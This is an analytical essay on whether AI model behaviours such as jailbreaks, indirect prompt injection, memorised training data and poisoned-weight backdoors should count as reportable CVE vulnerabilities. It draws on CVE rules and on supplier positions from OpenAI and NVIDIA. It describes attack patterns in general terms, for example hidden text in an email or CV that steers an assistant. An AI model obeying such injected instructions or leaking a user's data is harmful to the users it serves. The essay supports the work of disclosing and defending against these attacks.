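# What should count as a reportable vulnerability in an AI model's behaviour

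## Reports, identifiers, bounties and fixes: the background

In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness in a product that lets someone break the product's security policy, for instance by reading another user's data. Outsiders find many of these weaknesses, and since the 1990s software companies and governments have developed a routine for handling them: a private report, a check, a fix, a public identifier, a severity score and an announcement. Companies that make AI models now also receive reports about what a model says or does. Many of these reports fit the routine badly, so it is unclear which behaviours are reportable. A behaviour is "reportable" here if the responsible organisation should accept, record and answer a report of it, whether or not the organisation pays for the report or fixes anything.

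### One vulnerability from start to finish

React is a free toolkit for building web pages, originally developed at Meta. In November 2025 the security researcher Lachlan Davidson found that one part of it, React Server Components, unpacked data from the internet unsafely, so a stranger with no password could run their own programs on an affected server.

In the timeline that React (2025) published, Davidson reported the flaw privately on 29 November through Meta's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports within its published scope. Meta's security staff confirmed the flaw the next day as part of triage, the checking and sorting of reports. By 1 December there was a fix, and the React team was working with hosting companies to test it and put temporary protections in place. On 3 December the team released the fix and announced the flaw as CVE-2025-55182. Many bug bounties also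 offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against good-faith research done within stated rules. Without one, probing somebody else's system can breach its terms of use or the law.

That label comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities that the MITRE Corporation maintains with US government money. MITRE shares the job of assigning numbers with several kinds of organisation, mostly software suppliers, each known as a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), and Meta is one of them. The record in the database GCVE (2025) lists Meta as the organisation that assigned the number, on 2 December, and that scored the flaw at 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. So a single company received the report, confirmed it, numbered it and rated it. There is nothing improper in that,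 and it is fast when everyone agrees, but it becomes awkward when the supplier and the finder disagree.

Davidson, who found the flaw, puts the first working public attack at about 30 hours after the announcement (*React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*, 2025). On 5 December the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Finders report in private first because a published fix also shows attackers where to look.

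React was an easy case. In harder cases, it matters who makes each decision. The finder chooses whether to report privately, since the CVE Program requires no particular disclosure policy. The supplier triages the report and writes the fix. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most fitting scope, usually the supplier, the right of first refusal on assigning an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still secret and the supplier's CNA finds no vulnerability, the finder has to open a dispute, so a finder who has gone public is in a stronger position than one who has not. If the supplier is not a CNA and will not request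 an identifier, or cannot be reached, the finder can request one directly from MITRE.

Until April 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, scored every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database itself. It then stopped routinely rescoring flaws that a CNA had already scored, because it could not keep up with submissions, which had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions have kept growing, and AI-assisted research is driving much of the rise. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 new CVEs for 2026, but the count had already passed 100,000 by 18 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Bringing model behaviour into this system would add to a queue that is already too long.

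### Five questions that people run together

"Is this a real vulnerability?" often stands in for several questions at once. They have different answers, and different people give them.

1. Should the organisation accept the report? This asks for little more than a working address and a reply. For AI even that can be hard to find: Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that many researchers did not know which channels existed, while developers often ran two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report.
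2. Is it a vulnerability? The supplier usually judges first. If it says yes, other CNAs should agree. The CVE Program has no matching rule that they should agree when it says no.
3. Does it get an identifier? A CNA should assign one whether or not a fix exists. Since August 2026 a CNA must also offer a way to request one free of terms that would get in the way of assigning and publishing it, or lose its right of first refusal.
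4. Does it earn money? That depends on the bounty's scope and the payer's discretion. Meta received roughly 13,000 reports in 2025 and rewarded about 800, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025). Unpaid reports can include duplicates and mistakes, so the ratio says little about how many were worth having.
5. Will anyone fix it? The supplier decides, and nothing in the CVE rules can force it to.

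Unlike the React flaw, a flaw in Windows shortcut files got conflicting answers. Windows cut off long commands when it displayed a shortcut's properties, so a user who inspected a malicious file might see nothing wrong. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a vulnerability research programme at the security firm Trend Micro, reported this to Microsoft on 20 September 2024. According to the timeline in ZDI's *(0Day) Microsoft Windows LNK File UI Misrepresentation Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later and, four days after that, judged that it fell below the bar for servicing. ZDI sent more information, but Microsoft held to its view in March 2025, and ZDI made the flaw public.

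ZDI also warned that nearly a dozen groups had been exploiting the flaw for years. Microsoft accepted the report but declined to service the flaw. A spokesperson, quoted by Information Security Buzz, referred to "the UI experience described in the report" and said the company would consider addressing it later. ZDI, which is itself a CNA, assigned the identifier, and the CVE Program's record of the same title (2025) is dated 26 August 2025, eleven months after the report. By then Microsoft had apparently begun to mitigate the flaw by changing the display, without announcing it. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Silently Mitigated Exploited LNK Vulnerability* reports that Acros Security first dated that change to November, then corrected the date to June. Sources also differ on the flaw's severity, which SecurityWeek gives as 7.0 and OSV's *CVE-2025-9491* (2025) lists as 7.8.

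AI suppliers produce other combinations. OpenAI (2025), also a CNA, generally assigns no identifier to faults on its own servers. Such a fault can be a genuine vulnerability, be fixed quickly and earn its finder a bounty, yet never appear on the CVE list. OpenAI also excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including model hallucinations and bypassed safeguards, from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels. By calling these problems vulnerabilities but excluding them, OpenAI in effect answers yes to the first question and no to the third before anyone has looked at the particular case. Under the CVE rules, a CNA may not decide whether to assign an identifier solely because a product uses AI, so an exclusion like this one has to be based on something about the problem itself.

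### How a model works, and how people get round its safeguards

A chat model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how likely each possible next token is. It picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The sequence includes the supplier's standing instructions, any further instructions from the deployer (the organisation that sets the model up for its own users), the user's question and any document the user has attached. An official of the NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, points out in IT Pro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* that the model only predicts the next token and has nothing inside it that separates data from instructions.

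An agent is a model combined with a program that carries out actions for it. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the sequence and lets the model continue. Many agents pause for the user's approval before risky steps, though many also let the user turn these pauses off.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from producing prohibited output or taking prohibited actions. Developers can train the model to refuse certain requests and use a separate classifier to screen its inputs and outputs. No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine them across training, deployment and later monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this strategy as defence-in-depth.

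A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most jailbreaks work only for some requests, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prohibited ones. Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it arrives in a web page, an email or a file. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the employer's screening system to approve the application. Usually, someone who jailbreaks a chat model is working against the supplier's rules, whereas in an indirect injection a third party is working against the user.

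Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately, but a model has no such separation. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore treats prompt injection as a risk that careful design can reduce but no product can remove, and one that is more serious when the model can call tools.

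### Where the software routine strains

Meta could confirm Davidson's report within a day because a server either ran the vulnerable code or did not. Reports about a model's behaviour are harder to confirm because a model usually picks its tokens partly at random. A prompt that draws a dangerous answer once may draw a refusal the next nine times, and the routine for software reports includes no agreed number of tries for confirming such a result. The person checking may also be testing a different version or product, because suppliers update models and offer them through many products. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the location, yet most reporting forms collect only the model's name. The React team could list the exact versions that fixed the flaw, whereas the *International AI Safety Report* describes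 progress for AI models as attack success rates that decline over time.

There is also no line of code to patch. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set in training, and the supplier's remedies are more training, a new filter or different standing instructions, any of which may make a failure rarer without ending it. This also makes vulnerabilities harder to count. CNAs separate one vulnerability from another partly by asking whether each can be fixed independently and whether the affected products share vulnerable code. In React's case, a second identifier, for the Next.js framework built on React, was rejected, which fits the rule that products sharing the same vulnerable code share one identifier. If two jailbreaks work on one model, nobody may know whether they have separate fixes, and a CNA in doubt should assign a single identifier. If one jailbreak works on five companies'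 models, nobody may know whether the models share the underlying weakness, and a CNA in doubt should assign five. The rules for doubtful cases are meant as a fallback, but with models doubt would be normal.

The third strain seems the deepest. A vulnerability is a violation of a policy, explicit or implicit. The rule that strangers should not run programs on a web server was obvious enough that nobody had to write it down. For a model that answers questions on any subject, no document lists every right and wrong output, and reasonable people disagree about many of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists specification, which means defining a system's purpose, among its research topics.

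None of this makes the routine useless. The program around an agent is ordinary code, and engineers can patch it in the ordinary way. The CVE Program also leaves room for cases that do not fit: a CNA that cannot reach a clear decision after an honest effort should lean towards assigning a number, so that people have a way to identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. How far that room stretches depends on the kind of failure, and five simplified cases cover most of the range:

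1. An email with hidden text makes an assistant send a user's data to a stranger.
2. A user gets a prohibited answer from a model in their own session.
3. An agent that a user runs with approvals switched off deletes files.
4. A model gives dangerous false advice to an ordinary user who has done nothing to provoke it.
5. An assistant shows a user a link that steals their password.

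## The definition of a vulnerability, applied to a model

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two parts, separated by a semicolon. The first covers a weakness, or several together, in a product that "can be exploited" to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy.

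If the second half of the definition only repeats the first, a report about a model has to show that somebody can read data, alter data or take a service offline. If it widens the first half, a policy violation is enough. Rule 4.1.2 supports the wider reading, because its examples of a security impact end with "another violation of security policy". The policy must still concern security, and the Program covers only "technical, cybersecurity" vulnerabilities.

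The rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) use "must" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options. Many of the rules that matter most for models use "should" or "may", so two CNAs can follow them in good faith and still disagree.

### The parts of the definition

Every CVE record must identify at least one affected product by details such as its supplier, name, version and date. A file of model weights (the numbers set in training) that anyone can download easily meets this requirement. A model that runs only on its supplier's servers does too, since the rules provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. Unreleased models generally don't qualify, because CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available.

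The word "weakness" fits AI systems better than it may seem to. CVE's companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), catalogues types of mistake rather than individual cases. According to Cisco, the network equipment company, CWE version 4.15 added an entry for failing to validate an AI system's output and marked an older entry, on recognition systems that handle deliberately distorted inputs badly, as AI-related.

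The phrase "can be exploited" excludes more cases. When a model gives dangerous false advice to a user who did nothing to provoke it, or an agent deletes its own user's files by mistake, there is a victim but no attacker. The second half of the definition doesn't mention exploitation, so a reader could stretch it to cover these cases, but "allows the violation" still suggests that someone commits the violation.

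Hidden text in an email that makes an assistant send a user's data to a stranger clearly harms confidentiality. In an ordinary jailbreak, where a user gets a prohibited answer in their own session, harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability is hard to identify, because the user learns something but doesn't read anyone else's files or gain control over any system. Counting the answer as "an increase in access for an attacker", another of the examples in rule 4.1.2, would also make a search engine that returned the same information vulnerable. The jailbreak can qualify only through the second half of the definition, and only if the ban on that answer is a security policy.

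### What counts as a model's policy

Suppliers publish several documents that resemble a security policy for a model. The closest is the behaviour specification, which describes how the supplier wants the model to act. Much of it concerns tone or helpfulness, and a model that is rude against instructions has not broken a security policy. The passages that do resemble a security policy cover whose instructions the model should follow, what it should keep confidential and which actions need approval. Even these usually describe aims that the supplier can say it never promised to achieve.

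A usage policy binds the user. Someone who asks for help with a weapon breaks it by asking, whether the model answers or refuses, so the policy alone is weak evidence of whether the product has failed. It is better evidence when the supplier also trains the model to refuse the same requests, because the supplier has then built a control to enforce its policy. Security teams are used to dealing with bypassed controls, although rule 4.1.6 generally excludes ways around safeguards that are inherently imperfect.

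System cards, the documents in which suppliers report a model's tests and safeguards, contain claims that matter when deciding whether a behaviour is a vulnerability. Rule 4.4 lists the violation of a "security policy or claim" among the matters on which CNAs have to use judgement. Under the rule on physical attacks, for example, such attacks are normally not vulnerabilities, but they can be if a product has a specific feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them. If a phone erases its data after several failed logins, a way to stop the erasure is a vulnerability because it bypasses that defence.

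Whether a finding contradicts the claim then depends on the claim's wording. If a developer states in a system card that no universal jailbreak works for requests about biological weapons, one working universal jailbreak contradicts it. If the developer instead reports that 2% of attacks succeeded in testing, the finder has to show a rate well above 2%, because a single success is consistent with that figure.

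The last policy is the implicit one, meaning what users can reasonably expect without reading anything. Those expectations are enough to show that an assistant should not forward a user's inbox to a stranger, but they help much less in deciding how much a model should explain about picking locks.

If a vulnerability depends on the supplier's claims, finders can report more failures against a supplier that promises more, and a jailbreak contradicts no claim if the supplier stated no limits for the model. The phone example suggests that the CVE Program can tolerate this. It seems a worse problem for AI, because suppliers can respond by promising less.

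OpenAI's CVE policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, distributed software and data, which is close to the first half of the definition. But it excludes model behaviour, including "policy bypasses", and the second half of the definition is about bypassing a policy. The exclusion is consistent with the definition only if none of the bypassed policies is a security policy. That is easy to accept when a model invents a book title, but harder when an agent breaks a rule about which instructions it may act on.

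OpenAI also assigns identifiers only to flaws that are exploitable and "important", and not to misconfigurations or informational findings. A behaviour flaw that avoided the first exclusion would still have to meet these conditions.

### The supplier as author and judge

A supplier writes the specification, makes the claims and, as the CNA with the first say, decides whether a report shows a violation. This circularity matters when the supplier decides that it doesn't. Under Rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should accept a supplier's decision that a report does show a violation, but this rule does little harm by itself because suppliers have few reasons to admit to flaws they don't have.

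By excluding jailbreaks, OpenAI has in effect refused the whole category in advance. Under rule 4.2.1.2, an advance refusal has the same effect as any other, so if the flaw is public, the decision passes to a Root. OpenAI's exclusion therefore doesn't settle the status of jailbreaks. But the flaw has to be public first, and publishing a jailbreak that unlocks dangerous information is what everyone should most want to avoid.

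Suppliers sometimes lose these arguments. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 7 January describe an anonymised dispute, apparently over open-source software, in which a supplier's CNA did not consider a reported issue a vulnerability. A second CNA took the matter to MITRE on the researcher's behalf and eventually published the record itself. Board members acknowledged that such decisions can be ambiguous when the guidance doesn't clearly cover the case.

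The minutes also state that the 72-hour period for assigning an identifier starts only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists. This seems to conflict with the text of the rule, under which 72 hours of silence about a public flaw is enough to bring in a Root. If the Board's reading prevails, a supplier that never decides whether a vulnerability exists could delay the identifier for a long time.

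A published record can also carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October describe a disagreement about records that stay disputed permanently. Some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to make the final decision. Others preferred to keep both views in the record and let its users decide. For model behaviour, keeping both views looks better, because the two sides will often agree on what the model did and differ only on whether a policy forbade it.

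### NVIDIA's argument for leaving models out

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes a general case against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in models. A framework here is the software that loads a model's weights and runs the model. NVIDIA paraphrases the CVE definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which omits the half of the definition about policy.

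Some model files come in unsafe formats that can run an attacker's code when a framework loads them. This is uncontroversially a vulnerability in the format or the framework, and switching to a safe format removes it. The dispute is over whether what NVIDIA calls the statistical behaviours of models, such as complying with jailbreaks or repeating private training data, also count as vulnerabilities.

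NVIDIA's first premise is that a model under attack is still performing inference as designed, applying its parameters to the input to produce an output. NVIDIA compares the model to a database behind a badly written website. When an attacker uses SQL injection to extract data, the database is working correctly, and the flaw is in the website, which passed on the attacker's queries.

Almost any flaw looks like correct operation when described at a low enough level. The servers in the React case also executed their instructions correctly. Even when a product works exactly as its makers built it, rule 4.1.13 says that CNAs may, but need not, recognise a new vulnerability because circumstances have changed. The rule's examples are cryptographic algorithms that faster computers have made insecure and plain-text protocols that people once tolerated. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that was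 a curiosity when people used chat models for fun might become a vulnerability once deployers rely on the model's refusals.

The comparison with a database also fails, because application developers cannot separate commands from data inside a model the way website programmers can with a database.

Memorised training data is the hardest case for NVIDIA. If a company releases weights that reproduce a real person's medical record when given the right prompt, that is a loss of confidentiality on even the narrowest reading. Anyone can download the weights and run them at home, so there may be no application to blame. NVIDIA answers that mitigations such as differential privacy belong at the system level. But differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the result, is usually part of training, so it changes the model itself. The first premise therefore fails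 as a general reason for exclusion, though it keeps some force for a bare model whose supplier has promised nothing and whose outputs expose nobody's data.

The second premise is that these weaknesses are common to machine learning as a class, so an identifier for one model would add no new information. Rule 4.2.3, which bans deciding by type of technology alone, seems to have been written in direct response. Notes from a workshop that the CVE Program (2024) held for CNAs describe the intention as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!"

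Rule 4.2.3 blocks the argument that a flaw can't get an identifier because it is in an AI system, but it doesn't answer NVIDIA's complaint that a record which fits every model is useless. NVIDIA is right about a record whose only content is that language models can be jailbroken, but the complaint doesn't apply to particular cases. Classes of weakness such as SQL injection belong on the CWE list. A vulnerability is an instance of a class, which is why products with SQL injection flaws get their own identifiers. NVIDIA's test, whether an issue is unique to one model, is stricter than anything in the rules. Under the rules, a shared fault affects how many identifiers CNAs assign, not whether they assign any. If an attack usually works on one version of a model and rarely on the next, that difference is also useful to a deployer choosing between them.

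Rule 4.2.14 supports NVIDIA's position better than any of NVIDIA's own premises. It covers products that are vulnerable because they use another product's functions. If there is a secure way to use those functions, each known product that uses them insecurely gets its own identifier. If there is no secure way, CNAs must assign a single identifier to cover all the products. If the CNA isn't sure, it should assign each product a separate identifier.

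Developers can build securely on a model that may obey instructions hidden in an email if the assistant can read mail but can't send anything out. They may not be able to if the assistant's whole purpose is to read mail and answer it. People will disagree about this, so the fallback applies and the identifiers go to the applications. NVIDIA's conclusion therefore seems right for prompt injection, even though its premises don't establish it. As a precedent, CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw that exposed private content, against GitLab's software.

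NVIDIA's last premise is that CVEs exist to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". This fails as an objection to assigning an identifier, because under rule 4.2.7 assignment does not depend on a fix. CNAs should assign identifiers even for products that will never receive another update. Under rule 4.1.9, independent fixability only helps CNAs decide whether they are dealing with one vulnerability or several. If a fix is incomplete, the CNA may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep using the existing identifier.

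The lack of a discrete fix does cause other problems, including difficulty counting vulnerabilities, which may get worse. On 2 September 2026 the CVE Program's Board asked to change "should" to "must" in the rules limiting each identifier to one vulnerability, with penalties up to removal from the Program for CNAs that don't comply. This is reasonable for software suppliers, but a CNA that cannot tell related jailbreaks apart may be unable to comply.

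Secrecy is another difficulty. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that coordinated disclosure typically aims to keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. If no patch is coming, the finder has no natural date to publish. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for securing AI systems by continuous monitoring and updating. If security work on models never finishes, people will need a way to refer to flaws that are still open, which is an argument for identifiers.

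NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model whose training data somebody has deliberately poisoned so that it misbehaves whenever a hidden trigger appears. The poisoned weights are a specific thing that people can track, so an identifier may be worthwhile. By allowing this, NVIDIA concedes that a vulnerability can sit in the weights. The CVE definition makes no distinction between planted and accidental faults, and a model that misbehaves on a certain phrase is no safer for its user when the fault is accidental. The remedy does differ, since users of a poisoned model can often go back to a clean copy.

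These points remove the general reasons for keeping models off the list, but they don't make an ordinary jailbreak a vulnerability. Whether it is one depends on whether the ban on a particular answer is a security policy. When there is real doubt, rule 4.4.3 still favours assigning an identifier.

### What the CVE Program has decided so far

The CVE Program's AI Working Group grew out of a couple of extra meetings in 2024. That August, Board members noted that they were supposed to vote on new groups and asked for a charter (CVE Program, 2024). The group later surveyed its members on the specific cases in which they would assign an identifier. The results were "surprisingly mixed", according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for 22 January. The notes give no figures, so the size of the split is unknown. But if people who volunteered to work on this question disagreed about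 concrete cases, a finder has little chance of predicting what a CNA will do.

The group was also trying to define the differences between a model, a system, an architecture and parameters. These distinctions matter because NVIDIA's whole argument depends on where the model ends and the product begins.

By the end of April 2025, the CVE Program (2025) had scheduled a review of the first draft of an AI "playbook", along with a proposal to tag AI-related records. The draft that reached the Board in October was for organisations releasing products containing AI, and covered prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files. The group stressed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. The Board wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

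*No CVE No Problem*, an article by the security company Zafran, reports one of the group's early conclusions. The group suggested that prompt injections that merely get past a detector generally should not receive CVE identifiers, while those that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, can. This distinction fits the first half of the CVE definition well, but it does little to settle how the second half applies to models, and so whether most jailbreaks qualify.

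The August 2026 rules mention AI only in rule 4.2.3. Much of the CVE Program's work on AI in 2026 has concerned the use of AI to find flaws in other software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Program gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary CNA status so that they could assign CVE IDs to flaws their models find in certain software. On 19 August, the Program's Board reaffirmed that this pilot operates within the existing rules. OpenAI's own policy, however, excludes its models' misbehaviour from the CVE list.

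Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, examined about 128,000 CVEs disclosed from 2021 to 2025 to find which involved AI. There were too many to read by hand, so Maugeri built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system classified each record as unrelated to AI, a conventional flaw in the software that AI depends on, or an adversarial attack on AI, then matched the adversarial records to NIST's taxonomy of such attacks.

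About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two thirds of those, 1.05% of the total, were conventional flaws. The remaining 0.52%, about 670 records, were adversarial, and disclosures of this kind began to increase in 2024.

These figures fit the working group's view that most issues lie outside the model, but are weak evidence for it. CNAs decide what goes on the CVE list, so if suppliers exclude jailbreaks, jailbreaks will be rare on the list however common they are in use. The adversarial count is also sensitive to classification errors because the category is so small. A classifier that mislabelled one in 200 unrelated records would produce about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the study found. Maugeri recommends drawing on full advisories and sources beyond the public list, which should help with both problems.

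### A behaviour that appears in 2% of runs

StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* raises the objection that CVEs already create a lot of noise and AI systems are non-deterministic, so adding models to the CVE system would make things worse. NVIDIA doesn't raise this objection.

A flaw that appears only at random can still be a vulnerability, because the phrase "can be exploited" sets no minimum frequency. Security teams have long dealt with race conditions, which are software bugs that appear only when two operations happen to coincide. Reports of random flaws do take more work to confirm.

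If a behaviour appears in 2% of runs, a tester needs 149 independent tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The chance of missing it in *n* tries is 0.98ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at *n* = 149. A tester who stops after ten tries has an 82% chance of seeing nothing, and may close an accurate report as "could not reproduce".

| How often the behaviour appears | Tries for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance that ten tries show nothing |
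|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 29 | 35% |
| 2% | 149 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99% |

The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that the model stays the same. Tries within one long conversation are not independent, because earlier answers influence later ones. If the supplier updates the model partway through, the test is no longer valid.

Seeing the behaviour once doesn't establish how common it is. Even three successes in 149 tries are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 6%. If a malicious email is sent to 1,000 users of an assistant, that range means anywhere from about four to sixty victims. The range matters little for a jailbreak, since an attacker can usually keep trying until an attempt works.

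Finders can also mistake a lucky result for a vulnerability. Suppose someone tries 500 different prompts once each, and each has a 0.2% chance of drawing a prohibited answer. There is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, but any prompt that does is no better than the others. The finder has to rerun it many times before claiming to have found anything.

StackAware's worry about noise is partly justified here. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reports that the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one online code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, which had still reached the US government's vulnerability database. With ordinary software, a reviewer can at least look for the faulty code, but a made-up claim that a model misbehaves 2% of the time takes 149 runs to test, and some doubt remains even if the model never misbehaves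 in those runs.

The CVE Program does little checking of its own. The minutes of its Board meeting on 29 October 2025 describe the system as "attestation based", meaning it relies on what CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assert. Members discussed asking for stronger evidence where practical, such as proof of exploitability, and marking whether anyone had validated a record. Assigning CVE IDs to model behaviour without some requirement of this kind would be a mistake.

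### What a report should contain

At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July on flaws found by AI, open-source maintainers' representatives asked for short reports with a proof of concept, tests and just enough detail to reproduce the problem. They had ordinary software in mind. For a model's behaviour, reproducing the problem takes some further information:

- The model, version, product and access route, with the dates of testing, since a date may be the only way to tell two versions of a hosted model apart.
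- The complete input, including standing instructions, attached files, available tools and any settings that affect randomness. The finder should send this to the supplier privately if others could misuse it.
- The number of tries and the number of successes, each try in a fresh session, and separate from the runs in which the finder was searching for something that worked.
- The test for success, written down before the confirming runs. "The assistant sent the file to an outside address" needs no interpretation. "The answer was dangerous" does, and the report should say who judged it and how.
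- A comparison. If the model gives the same answer to a plain request 2% of the time, the supposed attack has added nothing.
- The policy or claim that the behaviour violates, with the passage if there is one. If the finder is relying on an implicit policy, a sentence on what users would expect and why.
- Who could cause the behaviour, who would suffer from it, and whether it also occurs when the same model runs in a different application. That last check helps to decide whether the report should go to the model's supplier or to the application's.

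In its guidance for the pilot with AI companies, the CVE Program tells participants not to assign an identifier to a flaw that depends on an unsupported installation or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security. A behaviour that appears only under settings nobody uses would therefore not qualify, even if the finder reproduced it many times.

A supplier also needs numbers to show that a fix worked. If a behaviour appeared in 2% of runs before the fix and the supplier then sees none in ten runs, it has learned almost nothing. Seeing none in 149 runs supports the claim that the rate is now below 2%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, the supplier needs about 3,000 runs without the behaviour, on the version its users have.

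## Working as intended: features, security boundaries and safeguards known to be imperfect

Security teams close many reports with some version of "that is how it works". This reply is often right, though it can be an evasion. For example, it is not a vulnerability if a program deletes files when its user tells it to. AI suppliers can give a similar reply about jailbreaks, because some users were always expected to get round the safeguards. Security teams have had nearly thirty years to work out when this reply is a good enough reason to close a report about software.

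### The argument over finger

In the 1990s many computers ran a service called finger, which listed the machine's account holders for anyone who asked. It had no bug, but account names help an attacker guess passwords, so many administrators turned it off. While MITRE was preparing the first CVE list in 1999, members of its Editorial Board disagreed about whether running finger was a vulnerability.

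Some wanted to reserve the word "vulnerability" for flaws that directly let someone compromise a system. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist, worried that a looser definition would spoil the word, as had happened to "hacker". Others preferred to include any feature that "permits or constitutes a violation of a reasonable security policy". Reasonable policies differ between organisations, so under this definition the same program could be a vulnerability at a bank and an ordinary convenience at a university.

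In *IMPORTANT* (1999), a message to the CVE Board, Steven Christey and Dave Mann proposed a second word, "exposure", for things that break only some reasonable policies, and a new name for the list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Board member Northcutt liked the idea in *RE* (1999), but asked whether it was a "back door way to call finger a vulnerability", since finger "does exactly what it was designed to do". Another member answered that an organisation which needs finger accepts the risk and tightens security elsewhere. Northcutt agreed, but still didn't see why exposures belonged on the same list, and half-jokingly proposed a separate one.

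The Board adopted the new term that August. The CVE Program defined a "universal" vulnerability as one that lets an attacker run commands as another user, access data in violation of its restrictions, pose as someone else or cause a denial of service. An exposure does not meet that definition but may, for instance, help an attacker gather information or include a capability that "behaves as expected, but can be easily compromised".

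This second description closely fits an ordinary jailbreak. The model answers questions, as it should, and somebody has found a way round the limits on which ones it answers. Whether that matters depends on whose policy one applies. A jailbreak matches none of the four kinds of universal vulnerability, unless one treats the knowledge stored in a model's weights as restricted data. That reading is hard to justify when any library holds the same knowledge, but easier when the model can work out things that no library holds.

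The CVE Program's current rules contain a test for vulnerabilities but none for exposures, although the list's name still includes both words. Their phrase about violating "an explicit or implicit security policy" is close to the broad definition that Spafford resisted, so Northcutt's worry seems to have been justified. The loss of the distinction is a nuisance for AI because a CNA now has to decide whether something is a vulnerability in cases that the Board of 1999 could have filed as exposures.

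### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft avoided the argument over words by publishing a list of what it intends to fix. It released a draft for Windows in June 2018 and, after comments from researchers, a final version that September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted customers and the people who find vulnerabilities to know how it decides when a report leads to a security update.

Microsoft asks whether a reported vulnerability violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough to meet the "bar for servicing". The Windows shortcut flaw did not meet that bar in 2024. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to issue an update or guidance. Otherwise it will consider the problem for a later version of Windows, though it may make exceptions.

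A security boundary separates code and data that have different levels of trust. For example, one Windows user should not be able to read another's data without authorisation. Microsoft counts only the separations it has named as boundaries, and the one between an administrator and the kernel, the core of the operating system, is not among them. An administrator already controls the device and can switch off its protections, so breaking into the kernel gives them nothing that Microsoft promised to withhold.

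Microsoft intends to fix serious bypasses of some security features, but by default it does not issue updates for bypasses of others. BitLocker, which encrypts a disk, is meant to stop anyone from obtaining the data while the device is off. Microsoft knows of no built-in limit that should prevent this, so it intends to fix any serious enough bypass. It treats User Account Control (UAC) and address space layout randomisation only as defence in depth. UAC asks for an administrator's consent before a system-wide change, and address space layout randomisation shuffles the contents of memory so that attackers cannot predict where things are. Both make attacks harder but have known limits, and Microsoft does not issue updates for bypasses by default. It does run bounty programmes for many such features, so a finder can earn money for a bypass that Microsoft has not promised to fix.

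Microsoft leaves these bypasses alone on the grounds that they pose no direct risk by themselves. The attacker still needs to find a flaw in a real security boundary or trick somebody. This reasoning depends on a firmer protection behind the imperfect feature, and a chat model often has none. Refusal training, classifiers and later monitoring are all imperfect, and a user who gets past them has the answer. The remaining obstacles are outside the product. For example, someone who has learned how to attack a power station must still get into its network. The station's defences reduce the risk, but the AI supplier doesn't maintain them and cannot promise that they will hold.

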